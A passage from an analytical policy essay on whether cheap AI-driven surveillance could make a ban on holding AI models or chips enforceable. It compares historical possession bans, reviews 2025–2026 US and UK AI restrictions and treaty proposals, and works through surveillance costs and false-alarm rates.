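Several things made this easier to enforce than a ban. Villagers could keep a useful tool, and they had less need of weapons for defence once the civil wars ended and the domains took over security. An ordinance of 1610 also provided that the authorities would annihilate any village whose people fought over land or water with guns, spears or bows. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. The system weakened in the nineteenth century as more people lost their land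 and some became outlaws with unregistered guns.

Japan disarmed its civilians in 1945 and 1946, under American occupation. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had confiscated more than 800,000 handguns, machine guns, rifles and hunting rifles, along with nearly 900,000 Japanese swords. The police inspected individual households, and most prefectures seem to have gone through five or six rounds of collection by 1952. An ordinance of June 1946 made it illegal for civilians to possess guns or swords, except licensed hunting guns and artistic swords, and the present law descends from it.

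Japan's postwar weapons ban is a much better example of a possession ban that held than anything from the Tokugawa period, but it relied on conditions that few governments could repeat or would want to. The country had just lost a war, foreign troops patrolled in cars, and according to the Japanese government the police already had records of civilian firearms. Enomoto adds that the police helped spread a rumour that the troops had special detectors and would court-martial anyone they caught. The detectors did not exist, but the rumour frightened people into handing in their weapons or burying them.

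### Typewriters in Romania

From 28 April 1983, a decree required all Romanians to register their typewriters with the police. Its stated purpose was to stop people from typing anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. The Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) reports that shops did not sell typewriters, and that owners had to register every year and explain why they needed one.

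Typewriters gave the state a choke point because an ordinary person could not easily replace one. The state also had a list of owners, which would give the police a place to start investigating whenever a leaflet appeared. Yearly renewal kept the list up to date and reminded owners that the police were interested in them.

It is hard to say whether any of this worked. Neither account gives the number of registered or unregistered typewriters, or of leaflets before and after the decree. Romanians overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, so the registry did not save the government, but it may have suppressed leaflets until then. It is weak evidence for either side, and its reputation as a success probably comes more from how sinister it sounds than from any measurement of its effects.

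### Handguns in Britain

Britain's handgun ban is the best documented of the successes. After a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane in 1996, Parliament passed the *Firearms (Amendment) Act 1997*, which added most handguns to an existing list of prohibited weapons. A second act later that year covered the smaller .22 calibre pistols. Lawful owners already needed a police certificate, so the police had their names and addresses.

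Before Britain's handgun surrender began, The Independent reported estimates of 160,000 larger handguns and 40,000 smaller ones. Owners had from July to the end of September 1997 to hand in the larger ones, and could take a flat £150 for each or request a valuation of up to £775. They surrendered 142,000 guns in those three months, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. Hansard's *Handguns* (1999) records a final total of 162,198 for England, Wales and Scotland.

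Owners surrendered about four fifths of the estimated 200,000 guns. The other 38,000 were not necessarily kept in defiance of the ban, because the estimates were rough and some owners may have sold their guns abroad. The totals also reveal little about criminals' guns. The register covered people who had been obeying the law, and when a minister was asked how many of the surrendered weapons had been held illegally, he replied that there was no central record (Hansard, 1999).

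In July 1997 the government expected the first act to cost about £135 million, with £50 million for guns, £80 million for accessories and up to £5 million for administration. It expected the second to cost another £31 million, according to Hansard (1997). The original estimate for compensation was much lower, at £24 million, as The Independent reported. The state already had a list of owners and expected to spend very little on running the scheme. It expected to spend far more, roughly £1,000 per surrendered gun, on making surrender acceptable. In the earlier formula, the payment worked like a larger expected penalty, since an owner who kept a pistol also gave up the money.

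### What separates the two groups

| Case | How the state could find holders | Replacing what it took | Lawful option left | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States | Much open drinking, but hidden organisers | Easy to make or smuggle | Medicinal and sacramental liquor | Broad at first, later hostile in many cities |
| Satellite dishes, Iran | Dishes on roofs | Apparently easy | State television | Low, with the president opposed |
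| Encryption software, United States | Known author, unknown users | Free copying | Use inside the country | Low among internet users |
| Guns, Tokugawa Japan | Domain registers and village checks | Needed permission | Registered guns for hunting and pests | Lords and villages both benefited |
| Typewriters, Romania | Yearly police registration | None on sale in shops | A registered typewriter | Unknown |
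| Handguns, Britain | Firearm certificates | Hard to buy lawfully | Other licensed guns, and compensation | Large majority in Parliament |

The most obvious difference is that all three rules that held had a register, while none of the failures did. This is the best historical support for the idea that information matters. A proponent of AI surveillance could argue that automated monitoring would let a state compile a register without asking anyone to sign it.

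The British and Japanese registers, however, existed because owners who registered could keep their guns. In Japan, neighbours also checked the entries. People who expect a ban have a reason not to register. A state could require owners to register AI chips while they are still legal, which would follow the British pattern fairly closely, but it is too late to do this for models that people have already downloaded.

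The number of holders may matter even more than the register. Britain had roughly one lawful handgun for every 290 people, while most Iranian homes had a satellite dish, by the minister's estimate. With a list and 200,000 guns to collect, British police could have visited every owner who refused. Iranian police could see the dishes but could not have visited 17 million households. The British ban began on the compliant side of the dividing line described earlier, and the Iranian one probably never came close to it. Small groups of owners also have fewer voters to defend them, which makes public consent easier to get.

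Ease of replacement is nearly as good as registration at distinguishing the bans that held from those that failed. A British shooter who gave up a pistol could not lawfully buy another, and a Romanian could not find a typewriter in a shop. But when Prohibition agents smashed an American's still, the owner could build a new one. PGP was the easiest to replace, since one surviving copy was enough to restore all the others. AI chips are hard to replace, like the pistols and typewriters, while model files can be copied as PGP was.

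A ban is also more likely to hold if owners give up little. Japanese farmers lost almost nothing under registration, and British owners received money and could still apply for other kinds of gun. Iranians had bought satellite dishes to avoid state television, which was their only lawful alternative. A government that banned open-weight models but let everyone use hosted ones would be closer to the British case, while a consolidator that cut off access to both would be closer to the Iranian one.

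### How far lack of information explains the failures

Lack of information explains almost none of the failure in Iran. It may explain why nobody went to trial in the PGP case, but not why the software spread. Among these failures, hidden violators were a large part of the problem only during Prohibition, and the courts were already overwhelmed then by the violators that agents had found. These cases therefore give little support to premise 2, that finding violators was most of the difficulty of enforcement.

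Premise 1 is somewhat better supported, because Prohibition enforcement was short of money and staff. But most states could have paid for enforcement and chose not to, and Congress never funded anything like the force that people in the field wanted. It is hard to tell whether enforcement was too expensive or the public did not want it enough to pay for it, which would be a failure of consent.

Cheaper monitoring would probably have made Prohibition less of a failure. A ban needs less public support when it costs less, so a lukewarm legislature might have gone along with Prohibition if monitoring had been a hundred times cheaper. Agents who knew the ringleaders' names could have used their few court dates to prosecute them instead of waiters and drivers. Occupied Japan also shows that a state with enough force can disarm people who never agreed to it. But Prohibition might still have failed,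 because juries would have distrusted the agents and anyone with sugar and yeast could still have made alcohol.

### The bans that people forget

These six cases are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often bans fail. People remember Prohibition because it failed spectacularly. When a ban works, the banned thing drops out of daily life, and later generations think of the rule as ordinary safety law, if they think of it at all. Few people would call Britain's handgun law or the phase-out of CFCs (gases in old refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer) a technology ban.

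For decades, the standard example of a successful ban was a Japanese one that had never happened. Kirkus Reviews (1979) described Japan, as Perrin portrayed it, as history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock. Perrin thought the case was unique in the history of technology and a model for controlling nuclear weapons, in a passage that the Nippon Foundation quotes. The confiscations in Japan in 1945 and 1946 attracted much less attention.

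The selection of cases probably makes bans look more hopeless than they are, though some of it has the opposite effect. Rules that failed quietly are forgotten too, and a sinister rule such as Romania's can be counted as a success without any figures to support it. Governments also choose what to ban, and many successful bans may have come before the banned item was widespread. Those bans would be poor guides to banning a model already stored on many disks.

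There are very few examples of bans on possessing things people already had. Britain's ban held, at least among lawful owners, and so did the one the occupiers imposed on Japan. Iran's ban on satellite dishes failed even though the dishes were easy to see.

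## What a ban on holding models or chips would forbid

Most measures called AI bans would let everyone keep the models and chips they already have. They restrict training, selling, running a service or supplying the government. The state would have to watch a different group of people under each kind of rule, and a possession ban would cover by far the largest group.

### Whom the state would have to watch

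A ban on making AI chips or training large models falls on very few companies, chiefly TSMC and the developers that can afford the largest training runs. These companies are well known and have large premises, so inspectors could visit all of them.

A ban on supply also covers sellers, exporters and publishers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo, and required licences for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The obvious suppliers of models are developers such as Moonshot and repositories such as Hugging Face. But models, unlike chips such as the H100, can be copied, so anyone who has downloaded one can supply it to others.

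A ban on access bars a company from letting certain people use models or chips that stay on its premises. In the same month, the Trump administration restricted remote use of advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). To enforce a rule like this, the state has to watch the companies that rent out chips or run models for customers.

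A ban on possession would apply to everyone who has the banned item. For AI chips, this is still a fairly small group, mostly companies and universities, but for models it could be very large. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. Far fewer people than that have a copy, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but even one holder for every hundred downloads would make 10 million.

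| Ban on | Whom the state watches for chips | Whom it watches for models |
|---|---|---|
| Making | TSMC and a few other manufacturers | Companies that can afford large training runs |
| Supplying | Manufacturers, distributors and resellers | Developers, repositories and anyone who passes on a copy |
| Giving access | Companies that rent out computing power | Companies that run models for customers |
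| Possessing | Every organisation or person with AI chips | Anyone with a large enough disk |

To enforce a ban on holding model files, the state would also have to monitor everyone who might have a copy, because it would not know at the outset who did. Most of these people would be innocent, whereas almost everyone inspected under a ban on making chips would be a chipmaker.

### Britain's offence of possessing a model

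Britain has already passed a law against possessing one kind of AI model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything "made or adapted for use for creating" sexual abuse images of children. That includes programs, electronic files and services, so the law covers a model's weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is guilty too. The law also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad.

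Section 72 did not come into force when the Act became law. In late July 2026 the official text still marked it as prospective, meaning it had no start date. Prosecutors could not yet use it, so nobody could tell from experience how well it works.

The defences show some of the difficulties of making it illegal to have a file. A person has a defence if they received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. The accused has to prove either defence. An internet provider commits no offence by carrying a banned file across its network, or by storing one for a customer without knowing what it is, as long as it removes the file promptly once it finds out. Section 72 therefore gives providers a reason to act on reports but does not require them to search.

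Staff of the domestic and foreign intelligence services, and of the communications intelligence agency GCHQ, have a defence for holding these models if they were doing their agency's work. So do staff of the communications regulator Ofcom who were carrying out its online safety functions, and anyone preventing or investigating crime. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), ministers can also permit other organisations to hold such models for testing.

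The words "made or adapted" narrow the offence. Offenders often take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child. The adapted model is illegal to hold, but the ordinary one remains legal even though an offender could start from it. The UK government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models to make abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers.

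Section 72 shows that a democracy can make it a crime to have a model file, but in unusually favourable conditions. The models it covers have no legitimate use outside testing and investigation, and hardly anyone would defend a right to keep one. Millions of people, however, could have ordinary reasons to keep a general-purpose model. The exemption for intelligence agencies would also matter more in a ban on general-purpose models, because a consolidator that copied it would let its own agencies keep what everyone else had to give up.

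### What the United States has restricted

An early American proposal came closer to a general ban. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American ties with Chinese AI. It would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, with penalties under export control law of up to 20 years in prison. Downloading weights from a Chinese server might well have been illegal under the bill. The offence was importing, so someone who had downloaded the weights before the law took effect could probably have kept them. Congress has not passed the bill.

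The argument resumed on 27 July 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. It had 2.8 trillion weights, making it the largest open-weight model so far (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Some in Washington wanted to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed foreign firms. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not listed them for how they trained their models.

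American rules instead focus on the government's own computers. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and orders the Pentagon to remove any it has, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The proposed China FIREWALL Act would also stop federal agencies from buying software built on restricted Chinese models. Zhou expects such measures to make companies that sell to the government wary of Chinese models in general.

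A government can enforce a purchasing rule fairly cheaply by requiring every supplier to declare which models are in its products and cancelling the contract of any that lies. It can't use that threat against a person who downloads a model at home and has no government contract to lose.

Congress has also tried persuasion. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In a joint investigation published in November, two House committees cautioned American companies against using Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had used them for tasks such as customer service and programming, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

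The joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the CCP (2026) compares Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The committees think models will be much harder to deal with, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, whereas a radio stays on its tower. They also found that much commercial use of Chinese models was hard to track, even though it was legal. A ban would give companies a strong reason not to disclose it.

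The quickest restriction of 2026 came on the evening of 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because someone might have found a way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first American export control on an AI model. According to Alexander, the government soon reversed its decision on Fable after Anthropic promised extra safeguards.

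The Fable order restricted access, and enforcing it required no surveillance of users because the weights were on Anthropic's servers and only one company had to be instructed. The next day the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business could download and run on its own hardware. If the Commerce Department had sent Z.ai the same order a day after that, the company could have taken down its own page but could not have recovered the copies people had already downloaded. The Fable order also shows why people want their own copies. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and companies learned from it not to depend on American services.

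### Two plans that start with chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed draft of a wider regime, a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards such systems while letting people keep using existing AI.

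The treaty comes close to banning possession of large groups of chips. Nobody could hold chips with a combined computing capacity of more than 16 H100s in one place, or networked to work together, outside a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, although some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

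The limit of 16 comes from the treaty's rules on training. The treaty would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore train a modest model, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

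A second limit caps the chips' combined memory at 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, needs about 1,500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, so any group of AI chips that could keep all of it in fast memory would exceed the limit. The model's owner could keep the file, and could probably run it in a monitored facility, but could not lawfully run it at full speed in private.

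The treaty would not confiscate model files. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ threshold, and many had been published. Scher and colleagues concede that it is not feasible to stop people from using published weights. The treaty would forbid only large modifications, by capping further training of old models at 10²³ operations.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also relies mainly on controlling chips. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspection. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either the United States or China stop them from running. The plan would end new open-weight models after 2030 but would not restrict those already released. Companies would still have to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough computing power could build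 comparable ones.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that none of this requires mass surveillance. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying its regulations are, and would raise chip prices by a few percent. He adds that the Trump administration introduced similar rules in January 2026, which require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and to certify facts about those customers' physical security and clients. Alexander follows the subject but had not previously heard of these rules, and he never saw Plan A's critics object to them.

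### Copies already downloaded and computers already sold

Alexander's argument is convincing for what Plan A regulates, because a government that inspects chip factories and data centres does not need to read anyone's messages. But the argument depends on the plan controlling new supply and leaving the existing stock alone. A ban on possession would have to deal with that stock.

Alexander draws a related distinction. He likens Plan A's rules to those for drug factories and pharmacies, such as the rules for the sedative Xanax, which most people never notice. But the American ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning, street searches and drug cartels, partly because every cocaine user has to deal with a criminal, while a patient who needs Xanax can get it lawfully. A ban on new open-weight models would resemble the Xanax rules if people could still use good hosted models, but a ban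 on keeping old ones, with no lawful substitute, would be more like the ban on cocaine.

Leaving old copies alone makes sense only if they are not very dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which would be more invasive. That possibility is no longer remote. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been deemed too dangerous for general release. A government that took this seriously might want to control existing models as well as stop new ones.

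Consumer hardware raises a similar problem more slowly. Plan A's estimate that training a frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers assumes today's methods. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, the plan would cap or tax production, or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander expects that doubling in the mid-2030s if there is no economic explosion. These measures would not cover devices people already own.

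Better training methods could matter more than the number of devices. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection. After four years, about one in a thousand consumer devices would be enough to match today's most capable models, though making so many work together would still be hard.

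The treaty would prohibit research that makes training more efficient, because its drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their research, which would spread power among more companies and countries but also give the improved methods to anyone with many ordinary computers. Alexander's claim that chip rules need no surveillance of households is therefore probably right for some years, and how many depends on how quickly training gets cheaper.

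### What counts as the same model

An inspector can recognise an H100 by its design and serial number. A ban on holding a model, however, would have to define which altered versions count as that model, because people constantly modify the ones they download.

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own data. This changes some or all of the weights, so the new file no longer matches the original. Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi model to build a product called Composer 2, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. A law that listed only Moonshot's original files would not cover a model like this.

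Models are also commonly compressed. A holder can store each weight less precisely, for example in four bits instead of sixteen, which reduces the file to a quarter of its size. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, but the contents of the file are completely different. Enough compression makes a model useless, and whoever writes the ban would have to decide whether the resulting file is still illegal.

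In distillation, a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of an existing one. The new model may learn a great deal from the old one without containing any of its weights. Investigators would probably need the training data or the developer's records to prove the connection, and an ordinary holder of the model would have neither.

American legislators have tried to cover all of these in one definition. The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to prohibit a list of Chinese models and their "derivative models". Zhou describes these as models whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted system through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*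 (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

The word "substantially" would cause problems in a criminal law. The internet contains so much AI-written text that most new models have probably learned something from older ones. The House committees also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If distillation makes one model a version of another, some Chinese models are partly versions of Claude, and a ban on one family could extend to models that nobody meant to prohibit. The Pentagon can use a vague definition because a contractor can ask before it installs anything, but a person facing prison needs to know in advance which files are illegal.

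A legislature could instead define the banned models by their purpose, as section 72 does, or by what they can do. The table compares how four definitions would treat the hard cases.

| Hard case | List of exact files | Descent from a listed model | Purpose | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | Missed | Covered | Covered if tuned for the banned purpose | Covered if it passes the threshold |
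| Compressed copy | Missed | Covered | Same as the original | Covered unless compression weakened it too much |
| Smaller model trained on the banned one's outputs | Missed | Covered, but hard to prove | Covered if made for the banned purpose | Covered if it passes the threshold |
| General model that someone could misuse | Covered if listed | Covered if listed | Not covered | Covered if it passes the threshold |

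Defining banned models by measured ability best fits the usual reason for a ban, since people worry more about what a model can do than where it came from. But a model's score depends on who tests it and how. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Better instructions or a little fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the first testers missed. A file could therefore be legal when its owner downloads it and become illegal later because someone else finds a new way to use it.

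A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training would be more stable, which is one reason Scher and colleagues chose it. It suits a ban on training much better than a ban on possession, because inspectors can measure computation during a training run, but someone who holds the finished weights cannot determine the figure from them and has to trust whatever the developer published.

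Whatever definition a government chose, many holders could honestly claim not to know what they had. For example, a company might buy software that contained a renamed copy of Kimi. Under a law modelled on section 72, the company would escape conviction if it could prove that it had no cause to suspect this. A law without that defence would punish customers for what their suppliers hid from them. But the defence would give every holder of a renamed copy an argument to make in court, and the state would have to use some of its case capacity to answer those arguments.

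## What it costs to watch everyone and check the alarms

Premise 3 is that AI makes finding violators much cheaper. To find them through surveillance, a state has to collect records about people, read the records for signs of a violation, and check whether each sign is real. Collecting was already cheap before modern AI, but reading needed people until AI made it cheap too. How much AI reduces the cost of checking depends mostly on how many of the signs are false.

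### From informers to phone records

East Germany shows how many people surveillance took when people did nearly all of it. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 informers, roughly one for every 100 East Germans, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). It also had about one full-time officer for every 190 inhabitants. Officers and informers together made up about one person in 65, which in the United States today would be around five million people. Relative to population, the American Prohibition service of 1920 was about a thousandth of that size.

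Technology cut the cost of watching people long before software could analyze the recordings. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what American federal agents would spend to follow one suspect by different methods, pricing an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
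| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device attached to the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The big savings came from removing the agents. A radio beeper reduced the team from five people to two and cut the cost by a little more than half. A GPS device needed people only to install and remove it, and it cost about 1/300 as much as the beeper. The phone company's data needed no agents in the field.

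Bankston and Soltani's figures cover only the cost of getting the location data, not the cost of equipment or of reviewing what it recorded. Leaving those out matters little for one suspect but a great deal for a whole population. At $30 a month each, tracking the phones of 250 million American adults would cost $90 billion a year, and probably far less in bulk, but that doesn't include the cost of analyzing all their movements.

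Garrison Lovely recalls retired officials saying that American intelligence agencies could not review even 1 percent of the messages and calls they collected (*Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the Complex Systems podcast). He says the National Security Agency relied on keyword searches and transcribed many calls by hand. A keyword search finds only the words someone thought to look for. By contrast, Lovely says, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 went through the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron and found employees discussing fraud through a joke about the Cookie Monster.

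### Patel's estimate for reading every camera

In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over mass surveillance, Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having an AI model look at pictures from every surveillance camera in the United States. The estimate appears in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Companies charge for such models by the token, a small piece of text or image.

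1. A camera that supplies one frame every ten seconds produces about 3.15 million frames a year.
2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, that is 3.15 billion tokens.
3. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading one camera costs $315 a year.
4. Reading 100 million cameras costs $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but Patel gives no source for the number of cameras, the tokens per frame or the price. The total is a product, so if any of these is wrong by a factor of ten, the total is too.

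The ten-second interval between frames is probably the most generous assumption. In that time a person walks about 14 metres and a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than 130, so many cars would pass a camera without appearing in any frame. One frame a second would raise the bill to $315 billion. A thousand tokens may also be too few to capture small details, such as the label on a box. But a simple motion detector could skip frames in which nothing has changed, which for many cameras would be most of them.

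The $0.10 price covers only the model's input, and providers usually charge more for output. If the model wrote a 50-token note on every frame at four times the input price, the total cost would rise by a fifth, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the other assumptions.

Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year, which would cut his $30 billion to $3 billion in 2027, $300 million in 2028 and $3 million in 2030. He gives no source for that rate either, and the trend could easily slow, since chips and electricity will always cost something. But his conclusion would hold even if the price fell only threefold each year, because reading every camera would then cost about $370 million in 2030, a small sum for the American government.

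Patel's estimate leaves out costs that are harder to dismiss. Many cameras belong to shops and households, so the state would need legal access to them and a connection to each one. If every frame were 100 kilobytes, a year of pictures would fill about 30 million one-terabyte drives, though the state could keep the model's notes and delete most of the pictures. The estimate also includes no money for checking the model's mistakes or acting on what it finds. American police already use AI to analyse video on a smaller scale, in Real-Time Crime Centers, according to *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*.

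A more basic problem with using cameras to enforce a possession ban is that they can't show what is on a disk. They might show someone carrying a server into a building, but messages and records would be more useful for finding models and are much cheaper to read. If each of 250 million American adults sends and receives 4,000 words a day, or roughly 5,000 tokens, a model could read all of it for about $46 million a year at Patel's price, or 18 cents a person. Human readers would need about 16 minutes a day for each person, so the state would need more than eight million readers working eight hours every day of the year.

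This is the best evidence for premise 3. Even if the true price were a hundred times higher, reading everyone's messages would cost less than $5 billion a year, provided the state could get them in readable form.

### Bostrom's wearable monitor

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a far more complete system in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

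Penalties would not be enough to protect people from such a weapon, because in a large population somebody would use it even if they were certain to be caught. The police would have to stop that person beforehand. Bostrom calls the ability to do this reliably "preventive policing" and says no state has enough of it today.

To show what it might require, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name he chose because it sounds Orwellian. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. Software interprets the pictures and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, or send a drone or the police. The authorities could see what people typed and what was on their screens, so they would not need to break encryption. They could therefore detect someone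 using a banned model, but not a forgotten copy stored on a disk.

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 percent of its economic output. He gives no calculation showing that the price would get that low, though people sometimes take the figure as a cost estimate. At that price, monitoring 250 million American adults would cost $35 billion a year, close to Patel's figure for cameras. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

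The number of officers needed would depend on how often the software was wrong. If it wrongly flagged each American adult once a week, and an officer spent ten minutes on each alert, the stations would need more than a million full-time officers, or about one for every 230 adults, which is not far from the Stasi's ratio. If it wrongly flagged each adult once a year, they would need about 21,000, which a government could easily afford.

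Bostrom warns that such a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He does not conclude that anyone should build it. Even if a government built the system and left it switched off, a later government could turn it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate, but says it is uncertain how well such safeguards would work.

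His argument also covers a narrower set of rules than a consolidator might want to enforce. It supports the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. Keeping a general-purpose AI model is not such an act, though it could become one if people came to believe that the model itself could cause a catastrophe.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) thinks much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is over whether black balls exist. He describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which they are extremely unlikely, and says he believed something like it for most of his life. He now takes Bostrom's view seriously enough to look for a provably beneficial form of surveillance.

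### Why most alerts can be wrong

A false alarm is an alert about someone who does not hold the banned thing. Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when it covers a whole population and few people are breaking the law.

Suppose that 1 million of 250 million American adults hold a banned model. Software that scans everyone's records catches 95 percent of the holders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It produces 950,000 true alerts and 2.49 million false ones, so about 28 percent of the people it flags are holders. Now suppose that the ban has mostly worked and only 10,000 holders are left. With the same error rates, the software produces 9,500 true alerts and almost 2.5 million false ones, so less than 0.4 percent of the people it flags are holders.

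Bostrom thought that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A state that punished people on an alert alone would punish 263 innocent people for every holder, more than twice as many.

If the state checks the alerts instead, it has to pay for the checks. Banks' reports of suspicious transactions give a rough idea of how long each check might take. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) estimated 1.98 hours per report, while a bank lobby group's survey found an average of 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. At two hours an alert and $50 an hour, the state would spend about $360 for each holder it found if there were 1 million holders, and about $26,000 if 10,000 were left. With 10,000 left and 21.41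 hours an alert, it would spend more than $280,000 for each.

As fewer people break the law, a growing share of the alerts that the state has to check are false. This works against Kleiman's point that punishment becomes more certain as violations fall. The problem is worse for model files than for chips, because a ban on files has to be close to complete to work.

A state could reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases. It would not need to catch 95 percent of holders, because in the earlier deterrence example a holder gave up the model once the chance of punishment was above 4 percent a year. Suppose the state sets the software to catch 10 percent of holders a year and to flag only one innocent adult in 100,000. With 10,000 holders left, it would get 1,000 true alerts and 2,500 false ones, all of which investigators could check in a few weeks. If punishment reliably followed,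 this would deter a typical holder. It would not deter the people who valued the model most, and they are likely to be the ones left by then.

### A second check

The state could also test every flagged person again by a different method. Suppose the second check removes 99 percent of the false alarms and, for simplicity, none of the true alerts. With 10,000 holders, about 25,000 false alarms remain alongside the 9,500 true alerts, so the share of true alerts rises from under 0.4 percent to 28 percent. The cost of finding each holder falls back to about $360, plus the cost of the second check. A third check of the same quality would leave about 250 false alarms.

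AI could make this kind of repeated checking cheap. Patrick McKenzie, who hosts Complex Systems, describes systems in which a simple model passes doubtful cases to a more capable one, which selects the ones a person needs to see. The state could use an inexpensive model to read everything and its best model only on a few million alerts.

But the calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, and often they would not. Someone who edits films at home may download huge files and use a lot of electricity, so software that examines downloads and software that examines power bills might both flag this person because of the same innocent hobby. Two AI models trained on similar data could also misread a message in the same way. An investigator who knows that the software has flagged someone may look for reasons to confirm the flag.

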